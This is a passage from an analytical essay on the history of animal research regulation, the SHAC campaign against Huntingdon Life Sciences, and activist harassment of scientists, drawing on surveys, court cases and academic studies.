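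Congress passed two laws within five weeks. The Health Research Extension Act, which became law in November over President Reagan's veto, covers all vertebrates in research that the Public Health Service pays for, including through NIH grants. In December Congress amended the Animal Welfare Act, which protects fewer species. The Department of Agriculture enforces that act at private companies as well as universities. Bob Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate, and George Brown, the California Democrat who later proposed ending weapons work at Livermore, sponsored the amendments. They attached them to a large farm bill, which few members of Congress would have voted down over laboratory animals.

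Both laws required each institution to have an animal care committee of at least three people, including a veterinarian and someone from outside the institution. Under the rules that followed, scientists need the committee's approval before starting an experiment. The committee also inspects the animals' quarters twice a year and can suspend work that departs from the approved plan. If the institution does not correct a serious problem, the problem must be reported to the government.

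The amended Animal Welfare Act also set rules on pain. A scientist planning a painful procedure must consult a veterinarian and use anaesthetics or painkillers. The scientist can withhold these drugs only when scientifically necessary, and only for as long as necessary. A drug that paralyses an animal cannot replace an anaesthetic. The scientist must also consider alternatives, which in practice usually means searching the published research for a less painful method and telling the committee what turned up. Congress set up an information service at the National Agricultural Library to help. A scientist who finds no suitable alternative can go ahead with the procedure.

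Laboratories also had to give dogs exercise and keep primates in conditions that promote their "psychological well-being", a term that neither Congress nor anyone else had settled on how to define. After years of argument over cost and cage sizes, the Department of Agriculture issued rules in 1991 that largely let each laboratory write its own plan. Animal welfare groups sued, arguing that Congress had asked for real minimum standards, but a federal appeals court upheld the rules in 2000.

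Congress did not judge which experiments were worth doing, and it barred the department from regulating the design of research. So a committee might insist on better anaesthesia for a baboon, but the law did not require it to consider whether researchers should be injuring baboons.

The largest omission was of rats, mice and birds, which the Department of Agriculture had excluded from its rules since the early 1970s. In 2000 it settled a lawsuit by agreeing to cover them, but research organisations lobbied against the change, and in 2002 Congress wrote the exclusion into the Animal Welfare Act for those bred for research. Larry Carbone, a laboratory veterinarian, estimated in 2021 that rats and mice made up about 99% of the mammals in American laboratories. A committee still oversees the care of mice at universities with NIH funding, but mice at companies that take no federal money may have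 no such oversight.

### Did the committees change anything?

Both disgraced laboratories already had animal care committees. NIH complained that the one in Silver Spring lacked the necessary expertise. According to a discussion printed in the University of Pennsylvania Almanac in February 1985, Pennsylvania's medical school had a committee when the school reviewed Gennarelli's proposal. Congress therefore strengthened a safeguard that had just failed twice by adding outside members, regular inspections and a duty to report.

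There is decent evidence that standards of care improved. The University of Pennsylvania dismissed its chief veterinarian, started new training and had to send NIH quarterly progress reports. David Hubel, a Nobel laureate in neuroscience who defended the science and the people in both cases, wrote in 1991 that the lax standards of those years would hardly be conceivable any more. His account is more credible because he had no wish to praise the activists, but he was also defending his profession and had an interest in believing that its lapses were in the past.

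The committees' judgement looks less impressive. In 2001 the psychologists Scott Plous and Harold Herzog published a test of 50 randomly chosen committees. They took 150 proposals that these committees had recently reviewed and gave each one to a second committee. The two committees agreed no more often than chance would predict, even about painful experiments. This suggests that the verdict on a proposal depended heavily on where the scientist worked. A committee can still do good, whatever its final vote, by asking for a better painkiller.

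The reforms also did not clearly reduce the number of animals used. An article in the Laboratory Primate Newsletter of July 1986 predicted that new rules, higher costs and better methods would lead laboratories to use fewer. Laboratories reported using about 195,000 dogs in 1985 and about 59,000 in 2018, but their reported use of primates rose from about 57,000 to about 71,000 over the same period. Both exposés were about primates, so if public outrage had been driving the numbers, primate use should have fallen first.

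### Why these exposés worked

In four months, Pacheco gathered evidence that official inspectors had not produced. NIH had supported Taub's project for about 11 years and visited the laboratory several times, and the Department of Agriculture was supposed to inspect it too. Pacheco's photographs also caused a moral shock, drawing outraged people with no previous link to the movement into it, and PETA grew into a national organisation. The blockaders at Livermore could describe what a warhead would do to a city, but they had no pictures of anyone at the laboratory doing something wrong.

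Much of the evidence also showed researchers breaking rules that their own profession accepted. Even strong supporters of animal experiments could be disgusted by a surgeon smoking over an open wound. NIH could punish the laboratories without conceding anything about animal rights, and the grant appeals board said it was not judging the merit of Taub's research. The anti-nuclear movement had no comparable way to win over people who disagreed with it, because it objected to the work of weapons designers even when they did their jobs perfectly.

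Finally, Dole and Brown could offer legislators a modest bill that promised better care and left the experiments alone. Older welfare societies had been lobbying for tighter rules for years, and a House subcommittee held hearings on laboratory animals in October 1981, a month after the police raid. PETA wanted to end animal experiments, but the law made the experiments more respectable. Maryland's cruelty law can have a similar effect. It now covers animals in federally funded research, but exempts any work that follows a plan approved by an animal care committee, according to the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Definitions and Intent of Laws*. Another Maryland law, which looks like a response to the raid on Taub, stops police from removing a laboratory's animals until state health officials have reviewed the case.

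The exposés do not deserve all the credit for the reforms. NIH had revised its own policy before the sit-in. On 16 July 1985, while the activists were still occupying NIH offices, the agency's staff newspaper, the NIH Record (1985), described the stronger requirements and reported on visits to five institutions that would have to meet them. The Silver Spring case and the tapes probably sped up that revision, but the occupation came too late to cause it. Congress might well have passed a similar law eventually without the scandals, though it had shown little urgency before 1981.

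### From laboratories to beagle breeders

Activists have used the method many times since, including at Huntingdon Life Sciences in Britain, where a journalist filmed staff mistreating beagles in 1997. In 2021 a PETA investigator spent about seven months working at a beagle farm in Cumberland, Virginia, owned by Envigo, a supplier of research animals. Federal inspectors then recorded dozens of violations there, and the Justice Department sued in May 2022. Agents seized 446 dogs that veterinarians judged to be in acute distress, and about 4,000 others went to new homes when the site closed. In 2024 two Envigo companies pleaded guilty to conspiring to break the Animal Welfare Act and to polluting water. They agreed to pay more than $35 million, including an $11 million fine for the animal welfare offence, compared with the $4,000 that the University of Pennsylvania had paid.

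The dispute over Ridglan Farms in Wisconsin took longer and followed a different legal route. *What does the end of Ridglan Farm's beagle breeding operation mean* (Martin and Thomas, 2026) describes the farm as the country's second-largest beagle breeding operation. In 2017 activists entered the farm, filmed the dogs in their cages and took three of them. Prosecutors charged the activists with serious crimes but dropped the case in 2024, shortly before a trial at which the defendants had hoped to show a jury the conditions at the farm. Local campaigners then asked a court to have the farm prosecuted, and former employees testified that staff without veterinary training had cut glands from dogs' eyes without anaesthetic. In January 2025 a judge found probable cause to believe that crimes had taken place and appointed a special prosecutor. That October the farm agreed to give up its state breeding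 licence by July 2026, and the prosecutor agreed not to bring charges.

On 15 June the farm announced that it would release its remaining dogs, which the campaigners' site Vegan FTA celebrated in *Ridglan Farms Shuts Down Dog Breeding Operations and No Longer Keeps Beagles* (2026). The agreement explains much of the timing, because the licence had only about two weeks left. But there would have been no agreement without the campaigners' petition, and it allowed the farm to keep dogs for its own research. In August, CBS News' *Thousands of beagles bred for research get a new life* reported that the last 155 of more than 2,000 beagles had gone to a rescue centre in Florida.

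State inspectors had recorded nearly 500 violations at Ridglan, but CBS News found no federal enforcement, and noted that the Department of Agriculture's inspector general had repeatedly raised concerns about the department's oversight of dog breeders. The case closely resembles Silver Spring, where federal officials also had the authority to act but left it to local officials. The 1985 law had added a committee to every laboratory, but it had not made federal inspectors more willing to enforce the rules.

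Laboratories still want dogs after a breeder closes, and they can buy them from Marshall BioResources in New York State, the largest American supplier, or import them. PETA has already published drone footage of Marshall's compound.

### The retreat from animal testing in 2025 and 2026

The reformers of 1985 mostly left the amount of animal research alone, but since 2025 governments have moved to reduce it. In April 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a plan to make animal safety studies the exception within three to five years, starting with antibody drugs. NIH opened an office to promote alternatives, and said in July that it would stop issuing calls for proposals exclusively for animal studies. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has closed its primate research programme, and NIH has approached a national primate research centre in Oregon about becoming a sanctuary,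 according to The Transmitter's *What if nonhuman primate research goes away?* (2026).

Britain published its own strategy in November 2025, backed by about £75 million. The government wants to quickly replace some routine tests, such as those for skin irritation, and to cut certain drug studies in dogs and primates by at least 35% by 2030.

New methods explain part of this. Researchers can now grow small clusters of human tissue, called organoids, and use computer models to predict whether a drug is toxic. Congress had already responded in 2022 by removing the legal requirement to test new drugs on animals. The FDA's choice of antibody drugs also makes scientific sense, since these drugs are often designed for human targets and can behave quite differently in a monkey. But organoids have no immune system to infect and cannot make decisions, so they are a poor substitute for primates in much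 research. The Transmitter interviewed more than 40 scientists about whether neuroscience could manage without monkeys, while the government was already winding down the work.

American activists have also learned to oppose animal experiments on financial grounds. The White Coat Waste Project, which a Republican consultant founded in 2013, attacks the experiments as a waste of taxes, and it spent years publicising federal experiments on beagles. In May 2025 NIH's director announced that the agency had closed its last beagle laboratory. The group claimed a victory, and it probably deserves a good share of the credit, because its argument suited an administration that already wanted to cut research spending. That year the White House proposed to reduce NIH's budget by about 40%. Primate centres are expensive and their work takes years to produce results, so they would have been vulnerable even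 if nobody had objected to experiments on monkeys.

Britain helps to separate these explanations because its Labour government was not trying to shrink medical research, so hostility to science spending can't account for its strategy. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised to work towards phasing out animal testing, which suggests that campaigners and public sympathy mattered, and the strategy's timetable starts with the tests that are easiest to replace. In the United States, two of the most visible closures involved dogs and monkeys, the animals with the most public sympathy, whether or not a substitute was ready. New methods probably explain most of what the FDA has done, while activism and budget politics explain more of the beagle and primate closures.

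## How did a campaign nearly close Huntingdon Life Sciences, and why did it fail?

Undercover filming also led to the campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences, but the organisers wanted to close the company and had little interest in changing the law. Huntingdon's laboratories in England and New Jersey tested drugs, pesticides and other chemicals on animals for the companies that made them. In 1997 the British television station Channel 4 showed Huntingdon staff punching beagles. Customers cancelled orders, and the company lost money until the end of 1998, according to *Form 10-K* (2002), the annual report of its later American parent, Life Sciences Research. In September 1998 investors bought £22 million of new shares, and Huntingdon's banks agreed to leave a loan of £24.5 million in place until August 2000. The exposé had therefore done much of the financial damage before the main campaign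 began.

In the 1990s, British activists learned to close smaller businesses by concentrating on one company at a time, with a mixture of lawful pickets and sabotage. They had previously spread their efforts over many targets. *The Dynamics of Restraint in the Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty Campaign* (Ellefsen and Busher, 2020) counts a beagle breeder that closed in 1997 and a cat farm that closed in 1999 among the successes. In November 1999, Greg Avery, Natasha Taylor and Heather Nicholson founded Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, a company many times larger.

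Tom Harris, who later helped to run SHAC and wrote its history, *Your Neighbour Kills Puppies*, says the campaign chose Huntingdon because it was weak and owed so much to one bank that it would close if the bank withdrew its loan (*Tom Harris on the SHAC campaign and the significance of grassroots advocacy*, an interview on the podcast How I Learned to Love Shrimp). People assume instead that SHAC chose it as a symbol, because it was Europe's largest animal testing laboratory. The founders gave themselves three years to close it.

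### Why a bank gives way before a laboratory

Huntingdon could not give the activists what they wanted without going out of business, so protests at its gates were unlikely to persuade its managers. But it needed banks, insurers, shareholders and suppliers, and most of them could do without Huntingdon. Pressuring these firms is called secondary targeting, and pressuring the firms that deal with them is called tertiary targeting.

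Suppose, as an invented example, that a laboratory's owners would lose £50 million if it closed, while its bank earns £300,000 a year from its account, out of total profits of £1 billion. Protesters can cost any one firm £500,000 a year in guards, lost working time and worry. If they target the laboratory, its owners will bear that cost rather than lose £50 million by closing. If they target the bank, keeping the account will lose it £200,000 a year. The bank can avoid that loss by dropping the account, which provides only 0.03% of its profits. The laboratory must then find another lender for everything it owes.

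Now suppose the laboratory's account earns the bank £800,000, and the bank would rather put up with the protests than lose it. The protesters can then target a supermarket that sells the bank's credit cards, a partnership worth £5 million a year to the bank. The supermarket earns nothing from the laboratory, so it has good reason to complain to the bank. The bank will probably drop the laboratory to protect the partnership.

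SHAC did something very similar in January 2001. Just Food, a trade publication, reported that activists were about to demonstrate against Tesco, Britain's largest supermarket chain, because the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) had extended Huntingdon's loan. RBS, which by then led Huntingdon's lenders, provided financial services jointly with Tesco.

The method has limits. If another bank immediately takes the account, the laboratory loses only the cost of switching, so protesters have to convince every possible lender that it would be targeted too. A drug company with a half-finished safety study has more to lose by leaving than a bank does. Rather than leave, some of Huntingdon's customers asked the High Court for protection in *Daiichi UK Ltd & Ors v Stop Huntington Animal Cruelty & Ors* (2003).

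Other organizations can also press a bank not to give in to a campaign. When HSBC stopped handling Huntingdon's shares, the head of an association of 112 medical research charities wrote to question the decision. She told Nature Medicine that the charities were "no longer confident with HSBC's support". Together they spent £540 million a year on research, so a bank that upset them could lose much more than Huntingdon's account was worth.

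The Livermore blockaders could not put similar pressure on the weapons laboratory, because the federal government funded it and would not move the work elsewhere to avoid a picket.

### Who put on the pressure

A small group at the centre of SHAC, which Harris puts at the three founders and up to five others, found out which companies dealt with Huntingdon and published their details in a newsletter and on a website. Roughly 300 local animal rights groups then decided for themselves what to do. Most of them held pickets or handed out leaflets, and some occupied offices until a manager agreed to watch the undercover film. Others protested at people's homes. According to Ellefsen and Busher, activists held about 850 lawful demonstrations outside Huntingdon's two main British sites between 2000 and 2002, each with between four and 1,000 people. That is at least five a week, whereas the Livermore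 Action Group held five blockades in five months.

Underground activists used the same information to damage property and make threats, often in the name of the Animal Liberation Front. Harris insists that SHAC itself was a lawful campaign. Ellefsen and Busher found the boundary less clear, because evidence at the activists' trials showed that some people in SHAC's British organisation had taken part in both lawful and unlawful action. The police counted about 1,200 incidents connected with animal research in 2006. About a quarter were crimes, and most of the 1,200 concerned SHAC.

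The campaign's lawful protests got much of their force from the minority of its actions that were crimes. A former activist, whom Ellefsen and Busher call Dave, recalled about ten people disrupting a champagne reception for investors in London. One of them kicked over a table. The next day, Dave read in the Financial Times that witnesses had been terrified. The company stopped dealing with Huntingdon, and Dave was astonished that ten people had been enough.

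Many companies said they had left Huntingdon for ethical reasons. *Exploring Animal Advocacy And The ‘Radical Flank Effect’*, Faunalytics' summary of a study by Ellefsen, reports that people at Huntingdon told Ellefsen these partners had mainly been afraid. Huntingdon had an interest in this explanation because it made the company's own conduct irrelevant. But SHAC's organisers also thought that their movement seemed more dangerous than it was, and that this helped the campaign.

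### January 2001

Huntingdon's loan, by then £22.6 million, fell due in the summer of 2000. The banks extended it several times, finally until 19 January 2001. The Independent reported that the company made an operating loss of £4.2 million in the last three months of 2000, compared with a profit of £5,000 a year earlier. Managers have an incentive to blame protesters for bad results, and some of the loss came from trying to refinance the debt. Still, the company had been breaking even two years after the Channel 4 film, so the film alone does not explain the loss.

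RBS refused to renew the loan again. IR Impact's *That sinking feeling* (2001), an article in a magazine for investor relations staff, described Huntingdon as "only a couple of days away from bankruptcy". Lord Sainsbury, the science minister, had been speaking to executives at the bank, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *Huntingdon faces receivership as protesters target financial backers* (2001). On 20 January an American investment firm, Stephens, replaced the bank as lender, at first anonymously. The activist site Network23 claims that RBS wrote off £11 million of debt for a payment of £1. If that is true, RBS was willing to lose almost £11 million to be rid of the account.

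Harris believes that Sainsbury talked Stephens into the loan as a friend. But Stephens was also Huntingdon's largest shareholder and would have lost its investment if the company had collapsed, so it had a reason to lend that the banks lacked.

### A government bank account

The rescue replaced the loan, but Huntingdon still needed a bank to handle its everyday payments. By the summer, RBS, Barclays and Credit Suisse First Boston had all cut ties with the company. On 2 July, Lord Sainsbury told Parliament that the Department of Trade and Industry would operate banking facilities for Huntingdon (Hansard, 2001). The company could now process more than £100 million a year in receipts and payments, according to The Independent's *Bank of England agrees to bail out animal testing company*.

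The newspaper's headline was misleading. Ellefsen and Busher also write that the Bank of England rescued the company, reportedly hours before it would have gone bankrupt. But Ruth Kelly, a Treasury minister, told Parliament that Huntingdon "is not a customer of the bank", according to Hansard. The company was using accounts that the department held there. Hansard also records two answers from Patricia Hewitt, the trade secretary. She said in one that the government was giving Huntingdon no overdraft and would recover the direct costs, and in the other that ministers had agreed to provide the banking service if necessary as part of the January refinancing.

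This was cheap for the state and very damaging to the campaign. SHAC's method depended on finding firms with little reason to stay, and a government department has no shareholders or competitors. When commercial insurance also became a problem, the department provided it from December 2002, Sainsbury told the Lords (Hansard, 2002). Huntingdon again repaid the cost, although the government accepted that it might have to pay future claims (Hansard, 2003).

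The company also made itself harder to pressure. Its owners moved its corporate home to the United States by exchanging its shares for those of a new Maryland company, Life Sciences Research. They called America a "more hospitable corporate environment" and mentioned privacy rules that protected shareholders. In January 2002 Stephens announced that it would sever all its ties with Huntingdon, according to BBC News' *US bank turns back on Huntingdon* (2002), but by then the company could manage without Stephens, which transferred the loan to someone else. Harris says that Huntingdon eventually set up its own laundry, catering and courier services because suppliers kept leaving. This cost money but left SHAC with fewer outside firms to picket.

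### Expansion and collapse

Ellefsen and Busher divide the campaign into three phases. From 1999 to 2001 SHAC grew quickly and came close to winning, and in 2001 it began to focus more on secondary and tertiary targets. From 2002 to 2007 it spread abroad, while the underground activists became more violent and the authorities more determined to stop them. This phase ended on 1 May 2007, when police in three countries arrested about 30 people, including the founders. The last phase was a slow decline. One organiser remembered about 800 demonstrations worldwide in 2008, but more prison sentences followed, and SHAC announced its end in August 2014.

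More than 250 companies cut their ties with Huntingdon during those 15 years, according to earlier studies cited by Ellefsen and Busher. This count doesn't show how large the companies were or whether other firms replaced them, and some companies returned once the police had made it safer to do so. The count was therefore a poor guide to how close SHAC was to winning. The activists saw it rise for years after 2001 but never again threatened Huntingdon's survival as seriously.

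### Why it failed

State support best explains why Huntingdon survived 2001, its worst year. Policing can't be the main reason, because most of the arrests and new laws came later. But policing does help explain why SHAC never recovered its strength, since organisers were in prison or preparing for court. In Common Dreams' *From "Terrorism" to Activism* (2015), an organiser who worked on the American campaign recalls spending essentially all the working day on legal problems. *UK extremist groups*, a page by Understanding Animal Research, a British organisation that defends animal experiments, attributes the drop in extremism to the imprisonment of the leaders.

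Ellefsen (2021), in *The Unintended Consequences of Escalated Repression*, found, however, that policing initially made matters worse for the companies under attack. It radicalised some activists and discouraged others from lawful protest. A former organiser, whom Ellefsen and Busher call Rebecka, remembered that underground attacks became more frequent and more serious as the authorities clamped down on public protest. But the underground activists relied on SHAC's public organisation to find targets and give them a common purpose. Once that organisation failed, they had little chance of closing Huntingdon alone.

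Loss of public sympathy contributed less directly to the campaign's failure. SHAC could frighten banks into leaving without public support, so it could win in the City of London while becoming more unpopular everywhere else. But its unpopularity allowed ministers to help the company and pass new laws without much opposition. Several activists thought the worst moment came in 2004, when people in a separate campaign stole a woman's remains from a grave to pressure her relatives, who bred guinea pigs. The family gave up the business, but the public blamed the whole movement.

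The activists also limited their violence. They never killed anyone, and when attackers injured Huntingdon's managing director in 2001, SHAC's spokeswoman condemned the assault. Ellefsen and Busher say the activists held back because most believed in avoiding harm to humans as well as animals, and because they knew that serious violence would drive away supporters and bring more police. After the arrests, some wanted the campaign to go completely underground, but most turned to veganism and winning over the public. This restraint explains why the campaign faded without turning to deadly violence, but it doesn't explain well why the campaign failed, since greater violence would probably have brought the arrests sooner.

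These conclusions rest heavily on interviews from 2013 and 2014 with 20 activists who had organised the campaign, most of whom had been to prison. The researchers also spent seven weeks observing two trials, and interviewed one Huntingdon director, two police representatives, a member of a group that defended animal research and a defence solicitor. They did not ask interviewees directly about restraint, and few of the activists came from the underground side of the campaign. People looking back on a defeat may also remember themselves as more principled than they were.

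Ellefsen has a background in the animal rights movement, though not in SHAC, and *Taking Sides* (Ellefsen 2017) discusses the risk of bias. Activists and their opponents gave him very similar accounts of the main events and turning points. Their agreement supports his chronology more than his account of the activists' motives, which the opponents could not observe.

### What the activists concluded

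Harris, who was sentenced to five years in prison, still thinks that "pretty much any business can be shut down". He says SHAC was "just unlucky" to face Sainsbury, a wealthy supporter of biotechnology, and would otherwise have won within about a year. But another science minister would probably have done much the same, because so much was at stake for a large industry. Harris himself says that drug companies threatened to withdraw their investment from Britain unless the government stopped the campaign. Sainsbury also told the Lords in July 2001 that the home secretary was chairing a ministerial committee on animal rights extremism.

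Harris also thinks SHAC should have built alliances with other movements, looked for political solutions and told the public its own story. He admits that the organisers did too little to correct exaggerated warnings about them, because a company that believed the warnings might drop Huntingdon without any protest. In the long run, the same warnings helped to justify the crackdown. The local groups had also put so much effort into opposing animal testing that many dissolved when the national campaigns collapsed.

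Social Change Lab reached a similar conclusion in a case study that Faunalytics summarises in *Learning From A Landmark Animal Rights Campaign*. The organisation attributes SHAC's successes to its focus on one company and its readiness to change tactics. It attributes the campaign's end mainly to government crackdowns, and blames the bad publicity on the most extreme activists. It advises campaigns without central leadership to condemn violence as clearly as possible.

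That is good advice for a campaign that wants public support, but if Ellefsen is right that companies left because they feared the radicals, a convincing promise that nobody would hurt them would have removed much of their reason to leave. The radical flank helped SHAC with companies but harmed it with the state and the public. Because the same fear produced both effects, SHAC probably could not have kept the first without the second. A peaceful campaign could still use secondary targeting, but it would have to rely on embarrassment and inconvenience, which are weaker reasons for a bank to drop a customer.

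### What happened to the company and to animal testing

Huntingdon recovered long before SHAC gave up. In June 2005 its parent, Life Sciences Research, sold the three laboratories for $40 million to a company controlled by its chairman, Andrew Baker, and rented them back. Life Sciences Research's *Form 10-K* for 2008 shows that it used the proceeds and some cash to repay the loan that had nearly destroyed Huntingdon. SHAC had another success that September, when the New York Stock Exchange postponed the parent's listing, but the shares began trading on an affiliated exchange 15 months later. The value of the stake held by outside shareholders rose from about $13 million in April 2002 to about $284 million in June 2008.

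Revenue in 2008 was $242.4 million, with an operating margin of 14.8%, according to Life Sciences Research's *LSR Announces Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2008 Results* (2009). Revenue fell by 19% in the last quarter, but PharmaTimes' *CEO Baker puts in offer for Life Sciences Research* attributed this to the world economy. Baker, the chief executive, took the company private in 2009. It later merged with a supplier of laboratory animals to form Envigo, whose Virginia beagle farm closed in 2022. Envigo's testing laboratories went to Covance, a rival owned by the American company Labcorp. Harris says, with some irony, that SHAC did close Huntingdon Life Sciences, "but absolutely not the way we wanted".

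Closing Huntingdon in 2001 might not have spared many animals anyway. Regulators required nearly all the tests it did for drug companies, so its customers would have taken most of their orders to competitors, unless fear of another campaign had driven the work out of Britain. National totals don't measure the campaign's effect on commercial safety testing. The number of animal procedures reported by British laboratories rose from about 2.7 million in 2000 to about 4.1 million in 2013, but most of the increase came from breeding genetically modified mice, which had little to do with Huntingdon's business. Harris now expects politics to end animal testing, though he thinks activists will have to force politicians to act.

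## What did protests at researchers' homes do to them and their work?

SHAC targeted banks because they could easily stop doing business with Huntingdon. Some activists applied similar reasoning to scientists. A university will rarely close its animal laboratories because of a picket, but a professor may be able to change his research and keep his job. A protest at his home gives him a strong reason to do so because it also affects his children and neighbours.

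American activists who broke the law turned towards individuals around 2000. The Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology (FASEB), a coalition of research associations, examined 220 reported illegal incidents. Universities were involved in 61% of the incidents in the 1990s and individuals in 9%, HuffPost reported. Between 2000 and 2012, those shares were 13% and 46%. Another 17% involved investors and business partners, a group missing from the earlier figures. These percentages don't show how many more scientists were targeted at home, and they leave out lawful home demonstrations.

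### Britain in 2001

In February 2001 attackers hit Brian Cass, Huntingdon's managing director, over the head outside his home. The company's marketing director, Andrew Gay, was also assaulted on his doorstep. Ellefsen and Busher cite the drug industry association's counts for that year: 135 "home visits" to people linked to Huntingdon, 60 cases of property damage, and seven attacks that caused slight injuries. Serious violence was rare compared with protests at houses, but after February 2001 someone who found a crowd outside their home had reason to wonder whether it would turn violent.

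Some activists also tried to turn neighbours against their targets. They sent hundreds of letters spreading malicious rumours about people with links to Huntingdon, including claims that they were paedophiles, which a scientist would find harder to rebut than criticism of an experiment.

The association later reported that 32 company directors had received threatening visits in the first three months of 2004, compared with ten in the whole of 2003. These figures cover only threatening visits to directors, so comparing them with the 2001 figure of 135 doesn't show that the problem had nearly disappeared. The industry was pressing the government for a tougher response, so it had no reason to undercount. Cass stayed in his job for years after the attack.

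### Four scientists in California

Dario Ringach, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), studied vision in macaques. Inside Higher Ed's *Throwing in the Towel* describes constant telephone calls, demonstrations in front of his home and people frightening his children. Activists had been visiting his neighbours for a couple of years. In June 2006 the Animal Liberation Front tried to firebomb the home of Ringach's colleague Lynn Fairbanks. The attackers got the address wrong and left the device at the house of a neighbour in her seventies, where it failed to go off.

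In August Ringach sent the Animal Liberation Front an email headed "You win", in which he promised to stop his animal experiments and asked the activists to leave his family alone (Erlandson, *Researcher vows to stop using animals*, 2006). An editorial in the student newspaper, the Daily Bruin, said he had acted out of fear and had not changed his mind (*Animals vital to research*, 2006). He had put up with the demonstrations for about two years, but gave up within about two months of the attempted bombing. That crime, which was against somebody else, therefore probably explains much of the effect the lawful protests finally had.

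The activists ended Ringach's work on monkeys, but he still believed in it. He kept his post at UCLA, later studied vision in mice, and became a public defender of animal research. The Daily Cardinal's *Speaker discusses moral dilemma of animal research testing at UW forum* (2013) describes him asking an audience in Wisconsin whether they would save a mouse or a child from a burning house.

Edythe London, another UCLA scientist, used monkeys in her research on nicotine addiction. Activists flooded her house on 20 October 2007, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Animal rights group says it flooded home*. The damage was as much as $30,000. Less than two weeks later she published a newspaper column explaining why she used animals. First Things' *Guts! Targeted Scientist Defends Animal Research* quotes her as saying she had watched the harassment of her colleagues "with growing concern" for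 years. In February 2008 a firebomb charred her front door. Nobody was home either time, and she continued her research.

That same month, six masked activists pounded on the door of a breast cancer biologist in Santa Cruz and allegedly assaulted her husband when he confronted them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Animal rights terrorism*. On 2 August 2008, two firebombs went off in the city within minutes of each other. One destroyed a researcher's car, and the other set fire to the house of David Feldheim, who studied how vision develops in mice. His case shows that working with mice did not protect researchers from attack. Feldheim escaped from an upper floor with his wife and two small children, and he also carried on with his research.

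David Jentsch, a UCLA psychologist who worked with rodents and primates, had no personal contact with activists before a firebomb destroyed his car in March 2009. He responded by founding a group to defend animal research. The Southern Poverty Law Center's *Animal Rights Activist* reports that he soon faced daily harassment, including threatening emails and packages containing razors. He moved house, but a website published his new address. After the website's founder sent him what he took as a threat of arson, he obtained a permanent restraining order against her.

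Of these four, only Ringach gave up a line of research. But four well-known cases can't show how often this happens, because a scientist who quietly drops a project doesn't usually make the news. Ringach's decision became public because the activists released a statement about his email.

A similar case in Germany ended differently. In 2015 Nikos Logothetis, a leading brain researcher at a Max Planck institute in Tübingen, announced that he would stop working with primates after activists published undercover footage from his laboratory and he received months of abuse. Hyman and Goldberg (2015), in *SfN Submits Letter to the Editor to Science*, complained that extremists would "stop an important line of research". Five years later Logothetis announced that he was moving to a new primate research centre in Shanghai. The campaign succeeded in Tübingen, but it may have spared few monkeys overall.

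### How many researchers changed their work?

The journal *Nature* tried to measure the effect on scientists more generally. In January 2011 it emailed a survey to about 20,000 biologists, promising anonymity and offering a prize draw. It received 980 answers in two weeks, a response rate of about 5% at most. *Animal research* (Cressey, 2011) reported the results.

Of the 689 respondents who experimented on animals, 169 said that activists had negatively affected them or someone they knew. Nature asked these 169 whether they had changed the direction or practice of their research as a result, and 26 said yes. That is 15% of that group, which suggests how often researchers change their work when activists affect them or someone they know. The same 26 are only about 4% of all the animal researchers who answered, which is a better guide to how much activists had changed the field as a whole.

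Nature also asked people about their own ethical concerns. It put similar questions to the 291 respondents who did not experiment on animals, but asked them whether activists or ethical concerns had influenced their choice of research.

| Respondents | Activists had affected them or someone they knew | Activists changed or influenced their research | Their own ethical concerns changed or influenced it |
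|---|---|---|---|
| 689 who experimented on animals | 169 (25%) | 26 (4%) | 54 (8%) |
| 291 who did not | 59 (20%) | 5 (2%) | 84 (29%) |

Two biases may have inflated the 169. People with bad experiences of activists were probably more likely to answer. The question also counted second-hand harm, so a dozen colleagues of one firebombing victim could all have answered yes. Including colleagues could also hide a strong effect on the targets themselves. If only half of the 169 had been targets, and all 26 changes came from that half, then about 31% of the targets would have changed their research.

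The poll also missed people who had left science. It could have picked up those who had moved from animal research to other research, but of the 59 affected people who had done so, only five said that activists had influenced their choice. Nature asked this question only of people whom activists had affected, so it would have missed a student who avoided animal research because of something she had read. The poll is also nearly useless for the field under the most pressure, since only 38 respondents worked with primates. One American academic wrote of being "much less willing to conduct any studies on non-human primates" after violent protests.

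Cressey suggested that personal reflection might change behaviour more effectively than activism, because twice as many animal researchers had changed their work because of their own misgivings as because of activism. But Nature did not ask where the misgivings came from, and some may have come from an activist's leaflet or film. The comparison still suggests that few researchers saw themselves as giving in to pressure, though people may also prefer to remember a decision as a moral one.

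### What researchers would say in public

Activists seem to have affected what researchers said much more often than what they studied. A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech or research because they fear harassment or prosecution. In the 2011 poll, 711 of 980 respondents (73%) agreed that polarised views made it hard to voice a nuanced opinion, such as supporting most animal research but having reservations about some of it.

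Nature had asked a similar question in a 2006 online poll answered by 1,682 biomedical scientists, and *Scientists' attitudes to animal research* reports that 71% said the animal rights movement made it difficult to voice such opinions. The two results are almost identical, but the 2011 question was about the effect of polarisation, for which scientists could also be responsible, rather than the effect of the movement. At least one scientist thought the community shared responsibility. *Scientists share thoughts on animal research* (Ainsworth, 2006) quotes a neuroscientist who was more concerned about the scientific community than about the movement and saw "an unwillingness among the community to ask itself hard questions".

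Institutions appeared to become more willing to have researchers talk to the public about their work, though some of the change may come from a difference in who answered the survey. In 2006, 29% of animal researchers said their institution encouraged them to do this and 11% said it discouraged them. In 2011, the figures were 55% and 7%. Cressey treated this as an improvement among animal researchers, but the published tables show that Nature put the 2011 question to all 980 respondents, including the 291 who did not use animals and whose employers had less to fear.

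British respondents stayed worried after the protests had declined. Only 13 of the 66 thought activity against researchers had increased in the previous five years, and 25 thought it had decreased. Yet 52 agreed that activists were a real threat to essential research, a higher proportion than in the United States or the rest of Europe. The sample is small, but the pattern is plausible, because people who remember a firebombing may stay careful long after attacks stop.

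Arnold Arluke, an American sociologist, had already observed such caution in the late 1980s. He spent time in laboratories and interviewed 110 people, from senior scientists to animal-care technicians, according to Faunalytics' *Animal Researchers*. He found that many experimenters had to decide every day whom they could safely tell what they did for a living, which McLeod and Hobson-West (2016) call a "dilemma of information control" in *Opening up animal research and science–society relations?*. Some Livermore employees dealt with the same problem by saying they only filed papers.

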